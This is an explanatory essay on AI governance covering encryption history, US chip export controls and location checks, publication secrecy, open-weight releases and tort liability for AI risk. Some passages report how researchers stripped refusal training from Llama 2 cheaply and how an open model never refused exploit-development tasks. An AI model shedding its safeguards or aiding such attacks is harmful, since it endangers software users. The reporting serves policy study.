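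The cypherpunks wanted everyone to have strong encryption. At their founding meeting in September 1992, May read out his *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1988). In it he predicted that encryption would let people talk and trade without revealing who they were, and that the state would try to stop it. He conceded that many of the state's fears would be valid, because criminals would use the technology too. He also wrote for the Extropians' list. When he reposted one of those essays to the cypherpunks as *Libertaria in Cyberspace* (May, 1993), he remarked that mathematics could more easily do what mirrors do in Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, where they hide a refuge for capitalists.

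Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, put the argument into practice in 1991 by releasing a free encryption program called PGP, for "Pretty Good Privacy". Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Finney helped write the next version. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. A reader in Norway could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

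In 1993 the government tried to offer strong encryption that it could still decrypt. The National Security Agency had designed the Clipper chip for telephones. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it, an arrangement known as key escrow. Investigators with legal authority could collect both halves and listen to the calls.

The scheme relied on a block of data that the chip sent with each call. The block identified the chip and let investigators recover the key. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum and would not work if the check failed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed. One in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, would pass by chance, and investigators could not use that block to recover the key. Few people bought the chip, and the project had ended by 1996.

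The cypherpunks argued in legal terms that code is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, and sued when the government told him he needed a license. In April 1996 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. An appeals panel upheld her ruling in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to hear the case again. The government had already moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and in January 2000, before the rehearing, it let companies sell strong encryption products in most countries after a technical review. In April 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, held that source code is protected speech.

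The cypherpunks were on the winning side, but they had powerful allies. Software companies wanted to sell abroad, and banks and shops wanted customers to send card numbers safely. This history is better evidence that encryption controls were costly and hard to enforce than that a small group of programmers can defeat a government.

### The rules on chips

American controls on AI chips began in earnest on 7 October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license to sell China chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with one another. Nvidia responded with versions that computed just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by relying mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each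 figure it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit figures, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The threshold was 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400.

The Biden administration went further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited the advanced chips that most countries could buy. The rule would also have required licenses to export the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

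The Trump administration's policy toward China has changed more than once. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July after what CPO Magazine called intense personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, whose total processing performance (TPP) equals the H100's and is more than six times the H20's. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS imposed in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's sales for use in the United States, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff as they passed through the United States.

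China then delayed the chips itself, partly to encourage its companies to buy Chinese ones. The first limited deliveries arrived only in August 2026. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. About 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November, when Nvidia stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

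That month BIS also restricted chip rentals. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip had been able to rent one in Malaysia, and BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will give more than 12 million TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is about 760 chips, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can apply even to chips that a foreign data center already owns, if the data center takes on a new customer.

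The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| Controls of 2022 and 2023 | In force, with case-by-case review for some chips, including the H200 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | BIS formally rescinded it in November without ever having enforced it |
| H20 and H200 sales to China | Nvidia no longer ships licensed chips of this generation |
| Limits on remote rental | BIS issued the rule in November and is accepting comments until January |
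| Chip Security Act, which would require location checks | Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, but it is not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of newer chips to China for at least 18 months | The same |

The rental rule may not survive a challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access, which suggests that BIS once doubted it already had that power.

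### Who supports them

Several safety organizations and writers want these controls or stricter ones. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety's political arm defends the location checks in the bill of that name. Dario Amodei wants to keep chip restrictions on China while the two governments negotiate. Scott Alexander supports registering chips and their buyers, and MIRI would move all large groups of chips to supervised sites. In the LessWrong post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill is too weak. It allows "periodic" inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors would arrive at short notice, and it gives the government a year to impose requirements that she wants much sooner.

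Safety advocates joined a coalition that others lead. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, back the Senate bills to keep chips from China. Senators can support these bills without believing that AI might escape human control, even if they want American companies to build superintelligence as fast as possible.

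### Do the old arguments apply to chips?

The argument about speech hardly applies to chips. Bernstein wanted to publish an idea in a form that other people could read. Selling an H100 communicates nothing, and restricting its sale is like restricting the sale of a machine tool. The argument is stronger when safety advocates propose more than hardware controls. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods, which scientists would normally publish as papers and code. The Diffusion Rule's licenses for trained parameters also came closer to the old encryption rules, since parameters are a computer file.

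The cypherpunks also argued that nobody could stop copying. In 1993 Eric Hughes, quoted in Elon University's collection of early internet predictions, wrote that laws against encryption reach only as far as a nation's border and that the technology would spread over the whole globe. A single copy of PGP could supply a continent at almost no cost, so one leak was enough to defeat the control. AI chips can't be copied this way, and thousands would have to be smuggled into China before anyone there could train a powerful model with them. Few companies can make such chips, and they depend on machines from even fewer suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML. Chip controls can therefore slow a buyer down even if some chips get through.

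It does leak. The Center for AI Safety cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion into China in 2024. If these were all as fast as an H100 and did useful work 40% of the time, they could together perform

140,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second,

and reach 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training, in about two days. In reality the chips are of several kinds and sit in many places. A government that wants only to keep China behind can tolerate some of this. MIRI cannot, because it fears that a single project could kill everyone, and a leak of one-thousandth of that size would be well above the sixteen H100s that its agreement would leave unsupervised.

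Rental also weakens the distinction, because the customer gets the benefit of the chip while only data crosses the border, as with PGP. But a data center has an owner, an electricity bill and a list of customers, and BIS can threaten to cut off its next shipment of chips. The new rule still leaves room below the threshold. A company that rented 750 H100s without a license could perform 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second at 40% use and complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days. MIRI's agreement would forbid any larger run. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than a year, so the rule is much better at keeping Chinese companies from matching the largest American models than at keeping them from training models at all.

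Better algorithms will reduce the number of chips needed to train powerful AI. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that MIRI's drafters use, a model that takes 7,500 chips to train today will take 750 in a little over two years. BIS could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then have to examine more and more customers with ordinary purposes. Knowledge of these algorithms spreads through papers and code, as PGP did. Chips are therefore a good point of control as long as powerful AI needs many of them, and the old cypherpunk argument becomes more persuasive as that number falls.

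Hughes also made a moral argument. He called encryption "fundamentally a private act", and wanted people to be able to buy and sell without giving their names. Renting 750 H100s, which cost some $23 million at about $31,000 each, is not a private act in that sense. But the new rule affects smaller customers too. BIS expects sellers to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who owns them, and treats a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign. The anonymous customers Hughes wanted to protect will find it harder to rent advanced chips, even for harmless uses.

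Companies argued in the 1990s that foreigners would buy encryption elsewhere, and Huang made the same argument about chips. The argument is weaker for chips, at least for now, because a good programmer can write an encryption program, while China still struggles to match Nvidia. Nvidia also has plenty of other buyers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rental rule might reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), but Nvidia replied that unmet demand for its newest chips would make up for the loss.

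The largest difference is how bad the worst outcome could be. May accepted that encryption would help some dangerous people, including criminals, and thought freedom was worth it. A safety advocate can agree with him about encryption, because its worst users could not have killed everyone, but reject the same tradeoff for superintelligence.

### How a chip can show where it is

The Chip Security Act would let companies use inspections, written assurances or signals to confirm that a chip is where it should be. The signal method relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay.

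In an optical cable, light covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows at most 100 kilometers of distance. Suppose a chip should be in Singapore but a smuggler has moved it to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away. Its reply to a landmark in Singapore cannot arrive in less than

3,800 ÷ 100 = 38 milliseconds,

whereas a chip in the same city could answer in one or two. The smuggler can delay a reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The signature is there to prevent another machine in Singapore from answering on the chip's behalf, so the method depends on keeping the secret key inside the chip.

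The Center for AI Safety says this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update. A disconnected chip won't respond, and an inspector then has to find out why. The method also doesn't reveal who is using the chip, so a Chinese company that rents an H100 in Singapore would pass every test.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged this the most practical method if inspectors follow up the leads it produces. It found that the cost would be manageable but not trivial, and that supporters had given too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It recommended that a single body track where every chip belongs, even after resale, and that an independent operator run the servers.

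Nvidia's actions have undermined the industry's claim that tracking chips might be impossible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him it was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia began to require "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its tracking software if they operate outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software already covered more than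 100,000 chips and works partly by measuring signal delays.

### The back-door objection

A back door is a hidden way into a system that its owner does not control. In August 2025 Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a back door would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who stole the means to use it could disable chips everywhere. Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centers. The company compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia was also responding to Chinese regulators, who had just summoned its executives over suspected tracking in the H20 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

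Nvidia cited the Clipper chip as proof that such schemes fail. The comparison is partly right, because Clipper concentrated users' encryption keys in two government repositories and many people refused to trust it. But the flaw that Blaze found let users escape surveillance rather than helping outsiders listen in. The lesson for chip tracking is that determined owners may defeat it, which is a different worry from Nvidia's.

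The Center for AI Safety replies that Clipper existed so that officials could understand private conversations, whereas a location check, in which a chip signs a random number, discloses roughly where the chip is and nothing about the model it is training. The company would keep the data to itself unless it had credible evidence of smuggling. The bill also bars anyone from interpreting it as requiring a kill switch. This is a good answer for location checks, and data centers already collect more revealing information, such as how much power each chip uses.

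The Center's reply is less fair when it quotes Nvidia as admitting that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." It leaves out the word "optional", which comes just before the quoted words in Nvidia's post, and a check that the law requires is not optional. The more control the owner has over the software, the less it resembles a back door, but the easier it is for a dishonest owner to interfere with it. CSET's central register would be harder to cheat than the company-run system the Center describes, but it would give one body a map of the world's AI chips.

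The reply also does not cover everything that safety advocates want. Under Plan A, which Alexander defends, AI chips would eventually have a kill switch, and the Center says it does not want one. Designers could limit the danger by leaving the switch out of medical scanners and home computers, but a stolen key might still shut down a large part of the AI industry. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone may reasonably accept that risk, but someone who supports the controls only to stop smuggling has no reason to accept it.

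Between these two extremes, a chip could help verify what its owner is doing without exposing the work. It would periodically compute and sign a hash, a short fingerprint of the model in its memory. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful by itself, and nobody can practically construct a different model that matches it. If an inspector later had questions, the developer would show its training records, and the inspector would repeat a small part of the training to check that the fingerprints matched. The developer's secrets would stay on its own premises unless an inspection took place. The scheme would use the cypherpunks' own tools, digital signatures and one-way functions, to protect a company's privacy while the state enforced a limit. It would not satisfy an anarchist like May, who wanted to make such limits unenforceable.

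### Controls and the race with China

People who want a worldwide halt also have a reason to oppose the chip controls. A rule that applies only to China and a few other countries is a sign to the Chinese government that America wants to win, and may lead it to spend more on catching up. When BIS issued the rental rule, China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures. BIS (2026) described the rule as part of an effort to protect American "super intelligence technology", and promised to promote American leadership. Advocates of a halt see no value in leading the race, and hostility between the two countries makes the treaty they want harder to get.

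If export controls lead China to make its own advanced chips, American officials will not be able to track those chips through Nvidia, and governments will lose one of the few points at which they could enforce a treaty. Supporters of the controls can answer that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, that limits on chipmaking machines slow it down, and that a country short of chips has more to gain from an agreement. China's reluctance to import Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington allowed their sale supports the first point, though it may also show how little Beijing now trusts American supplies.

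The location checks might help enforce a treaty as well as export controls, but their current designs would have to change. CSET wants a BIS-certified operator, and Nvidia's software produces records for American audits. Chinese inspectors would have no reason to trust a register run by their rival, and under the current plans nobody would check the chips in the United States.

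## From free information to secrecy and restricted release

Chip controls limit who can buy hardware. Many safety advocates also want to limit who can obtain research results and trained models. That is harder to reconcile with the programming culture that many Extropians came from, whose best-known slogan was "information wants to be free".

The slogan "information wants to be free" is half of a remark that Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, made at the first Hackers Conference in 1984. Long Now's *The history of "information wants to be free"* includes both halves. Brand said that information "wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable", since the right information in the right place can change a person's life. But he said it also "wants to be free, because the cost of getting it out" keeps falling, and he concluded that the two were "fighting against each other".

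Brand was describing an economic tension, not claiming that anyone had a duty to publish. By 1997 the journalist Jon Katz was calling the "free" half of his remark the dominant ethic of the digital community. AI models fit Brand's full remark better than the "free" half alone. A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but anyone who gets the finished parameters can copy them for almost nothing.

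The founders of Friendly AI published freely at first. Yudkowsky put *Creating Friendly AI* online because he wanted every AI project to adopt its theory. Publishing it openly made sense as long as the theory only made AI safer, but if it might also help people build more powerful AI, the founders had a reason to hesitate.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A "data hazard" comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is making a bomb from nuclear fission, since a well-prepared developer could work out the rest. Demonstrating that such a bomb is possible also makes it more likely that someone else will succeed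 in building one. An AI company can therefore keep a model's parameters, which are data, secret and still reveal an idea by announcing what the model can do.

Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because people infer that the secret must be valuable. An attempt on LessWrong soon became a famous example. In July 2010 Yudkowsky had deleted a post about whether a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help build it, and he then banned the subject for several years. The ban helped make the argument, now called "Roko's basilisk", far better known than most of what the site published.

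Bostrom also considered a country with a large military lead. Its inventions eventually leak, perhaps faster as the lead grows, so rushing to develop the next weapon may only help its enemies get it sooner. He suggested that such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it could while keeping an acceptable lead. Dario Amodei's proposal to pace AI development relies on similar reasoning. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common these hazards are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so his paper gives researchers a reason to think before publishing but no rule for deciding whether to publish.

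### Why openness may help now and hurt later

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would encourage its researchers to publish. Musk argued that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could dominate the rest. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, told Musk by email in January 2016 that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building advanced AI. Safety researchers were divided too. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI.

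In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom tried to explain why reasonable people disagreed about openness. He thought it was mostly good in the short run. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so publishing it lets more people benefit. Forcing companies to publish might discourage them from investing, but a laboratory that chose to share somewhat more of its basic research would probably do good and speed up progress.

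In the long run, openness makes the race closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them stay near the front. Bostrom imagined that the last part of the safety work could begin only once an AI was otherwise finished, and would take six months. A developer with a year's lead could stop to do this work, but one whose rivals were a month behind would lose the lead to someone less careful. That developer would also lose the lead if a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

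More competitors also make it likelier that someone will refuse to wait. Suppose that each developer near the front has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27, or 27%.

With twenty developers it is about 88%.

Bostrom took the political advantages of openness seriously. Openness makes it less likely that a few people will capture all the benefits of advanced AI, or that a singleton will form. Many libertarians would welcome the absence of a singleton, but Bostrom feared that a divided world might never control a technology that favored attackers. He was unconvinced by Musk's suggestion that many AIs would keep one another in check, because openness would encourage developers to copy the same design, along with its flaws. He was more favorable to openness about safety methods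 and developers' goals.

The argument for secrecy depends on the leading developer using its lead to make AI safe. If it would instead use the extra time to build something more powerful, or to gain power over everyone else, openness gives up much less.

### Secret research at MIRI

MIRI was cautious about publication even when it still published most of its work. Before releasing a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, it tried to make sure the theory was not dangerous. In November 2018, Nate Soares announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result inside the institute unless they decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

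Soares could not predict whether a better understanding of AI would also help people build it. He compared two branches of mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of the largest error a calculation could contain. It makes answers more reliable without making computers faster, so its inventor could publish with a clear conscience. Probability theory cannot by itself recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI did not know which branch its theories would resemble, and it might take five or ten years to find out.

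Soares also thought privacy would help MIRI's researchers think. They had noticed themselves flinching from ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. He thought outsiders would lose little while they waited. He compared MIRI's early work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned Faraday's intuitions about electricity and magnetism into equations.

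MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would have more trouble recruiting researchers and would get less criticism from scientists elsewhere, and donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. Two years later, MIRI admitted that the research had largely failed. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, but it meant that few outsiders could have spotted a mistake in time. Outsiders still cannot judge whether the results were ever dangerous enough to hide.

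Max More could not have objected to this policy on political grounds, since it restricted only people who had agreed to work at MIRI. The research bans in MIRI's later draft treaty, however, would apply to scientists without their consent.

### OpenAI and GPT-2

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to keep sharing research on safety and policy, but expected to publish less of its other research because of safety and security concerns. It first held back work for these reasons in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text plausibly for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam, so it published only a version with about one-twelfth as many parameters as the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong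 evidence of misuse.

Other people could already make their own versions of GPT-2. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two Brown University graduates, released a copy trained with about $50,000 worth of donated computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had built one earlier that summer and planned to publish it, but OpenAI's staff and others talked him out of it. He later cofounded EleutherAI, which released some of the largest open models of their time, and then campaigned for governments to prohibit superintelligence. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model as good as GPT-2 for $672, about one seventy-fifth of what the 2019 copy had cost.

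Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement before leaving to help found Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that the predicted misuses had all appeared, but later than he had expected. The experience made him wary of strict policies based on forecasts. He listed some he now doubted, including licenses for AI developers, rules that make open models harder to release, and a worldwide shutdown of AI development.

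In 2025 OpenAI said it had been more cautious with GPT-2 than the model's apparent power warranted. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and since left the company, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. He pointed out that it had released the model in steps and published what it learned at each one, as it still claimed to do with new models. He accepted that releasing the model immediately would probably have been harmless, but thought it would have been irresponsible given what people knew in 2019.

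Brundage is right that people should judge a precaution by what was known at the time. But nobody has shown that the delay prevented any harm, so it cannot count as a success for secrecy. It caused little inconvenience, since few people needed the full model during those nine months. But it did lasting damage to credibility, because opponents of AI regulation still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm.

OpenAI became more secretive anyway. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. Sutskever, who had helped write the GPT-2 announcement, told The Verge that the company had been "flat out" wrong to be so open originally, because it made no sense to give away something as powerful as AGI. Secrecy was also profitable by then, since OpenAI was selling access to its models.

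### The dispute over open weights

Meta took the opposite course. In February 2023 it offered a group of models called LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted their parameters, or "weights", for anyone to download. In July Meta published the next version openly. That September protesters outside its San Francisco office called this "irreversible proliferation".

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. Users can also remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. In October 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues reported that they had removed nearly all the refusals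 from the largest Llama 2 chat model using one GPU and less than $200.

Some open models need little tampering to be misused. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. The model refused most requests whose malicious purpose was obvious, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks.

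Defenders of open weights reply that a ban would leave the most powerful technology to a few companies and the governments that supervise them. Musk argued this in 2015, and the cypherpunks said something similar about encryption. People who run a model on their own machines don't have to send their questions to anyone. AISI counts this privacy among the benefits of open models, and adds that nobody can alter or discontinue a model its users depend on.

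They also argue that secrecy harms safety research. To study how a model works internally, researchers need its weights, and AISI uses open models for some of its own research. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, did such research at EleutherAI and has defended open models. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere found a way to make such models somewhat safer by removing texts about biological threats from the training data. The resulting model withstood extensive attempts to teach it that material afterwards. But it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and the method is less promising for hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

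In a 2024 paper on the social effects of open models, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked critics to count only the added risk. If a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine, publishing a model changes little. This is a fair demand, and it was a strong defense of the models of 2023, but it has to be made again for each more capable model. In January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. That August, the company published open weights for the first time since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI tried to measure the added risk by training the model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the result fell short of the company's own danger threshold.

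Such tests let a developer decide case by case, but someone may find a better way to draw out a model's dangerous abilities when it is too late to recall the copies.

### How far open models trail

If open models soon match the best closed ones, a company that keeps its model private only delays misuse. Epoch AI, one of several organizations that have estimated the delay, found that between January and May 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. The difference in scores was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

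In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) took the best open model available on each day and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It averaged six months when they required the open model to score higher than the closed one, rather than plausibly match it.

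AISI tested models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks and attacks on simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result from October for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

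| Estimate | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
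| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

All the estimates put the delay at less than a year, but they don't show a clear trend. The general gap grew slightly while AISI's figure for hacking shrank, and Epoch's later figure for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range. All the estimates may be too low, because companies sometimes hold back their best models, so Epoch can't include them, and developers may also tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public tests with private ones, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight.

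Even eight months is not much longer than the six that Bostrom's imaginary developer needed to finish its safety work. A company that stopped for that long today might resume with open models close behind it, and its closed competitors would probably have passed it. Withholding weights therefore gives a company some time but cannot replace an agreement to slow down. It also does nothing about the danger MIRI fears most, an AI that escapes from the company that built it.

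### Selected access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, including large technology companies, so that they could repair their own systems first. Amodei had co-written the GPT-2 paper, but this time outside tests supported the concern. On a set of recent flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's tests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2.

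OpenAI instead restricted particular functions of GPT-6 Astra, which it classified in September as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety rules. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen that access gradually.

Both companies hope defenders will use the head start. If open models trail Mythos Preview in hacking by the same six to seven months, one would match it in October or November 2026. AISI cautions that past gaps do not predict whether open developers can reproduce such a large jump. Six months may be enough for a browser company to fix its most serious flaws, but many hospitals and small businesses take longer to install an update.

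Even the fixes can help attackers. The developers of Firefox, an open-source browser, publish the code that fixes a flaw before most users receive the new version. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Defenders now have less time between revealing a flaw and facing an attack that uses it. Programmers have long held that publishing source code makes software safer because more people can find the flaws, and that may still be true on balance.

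Limited access may also slow imitators. A developer can train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 without permission. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and nobody has proved the claim. If it is true, closed companies helped create the open model that follows them, much as Bostrom's leading country ends up fighting its own inventions. Companies can hardly prevent distillation while selling their models to the public, but they can reduce it by vetting customers.

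Under selected access, Anthropic and OpenAI decide which organizations may use the strongest defensive tools in the world, and those they leave out have no right of appeal. Independent researchers can examine such a model only if the company lets them. Krakovna's colleagues feared this outcome ten years earlier. A libertarian can defend the companies' right to choose their customers, but would find it harder to defend a law against publishing weights, because it would stop developers from sharing their own work. Without such a law, the companies' restrictions will soon matter little if open models keep following six months behind.

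## Liability, insurance and private auditors as alternatives to direct control

People who fear AI but distrust officials can support laws that make developers pay for harm instead of laws that restrict what they may build. In 1991, Max More wanted the law to rely chiefly on restitution, and several later proposals for AI work similarly. They leave the main judgments to courts, insurers or private auditors, and require no license to train a model. Few of the people behind these proposals were Extropians, but the proposals are closer to the Extropians' politics than a ban would be.

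### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the most detailed proposal. His research has mainly concerned climate change, according to Daniel Filan's introduction to the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Economists have long wanted polluters to pay for the damage they do to other people. Weil would apply the same idea to AI developers through tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever harmed them.

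In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary for LessWrong, Weil identified two gaps in American law. One is that victims usually have to prove the defendant was negligent, or failed to take reasonable care. This is hard when nobody knows which precautions would have worked. But courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbor's hand, its owner must pay even if he was careful. Weil wants courts to treat the development of advanced AI the same way.

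The other gap is that current law greatly limits punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil would therefore collect the money earlier, when an AI does a small amount of harm in a way that might have led to catastrophe. Its developer would pay for the catastrophe it had risked as well as the harm it had caused.

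The following figures are only an illustration. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 million of damage, and a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people. If the court values each life at $10 million, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and its expected cost is

0.00001 × $10 trillion = $100 million.

Under ordinary liability, the developer expects to pay only 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, because it could never pay for the catastrophe. It would be a bad investment to spend more than that on prevention. Under Weil's scheme, the court would divide the expected cost of the catastrophe by the chance of the small accident:

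$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion.

A developer that had the accident would owe this $10 billion as well as the $10 million. Before release, it would expect to pay 1% of $10.01 billion, or $100.1 million, which is the expected cost of both risks. It could then save money by taking any precaution that cost less than it cut from that combined total.

The developer might instead prevent only the small accident. If a $1 million software patch halved the chance of the accident without changing the chance of the catastrophe, it would save the developer about $50 million while leaving the public in almost as much danger. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil conceded that companies might eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about the catastrophe. He proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on whether preventing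 the small harm would also make the catastrophe less likely. A developer would then owe little beyond ordinary compensation for an accident unrelated to the larger danger.

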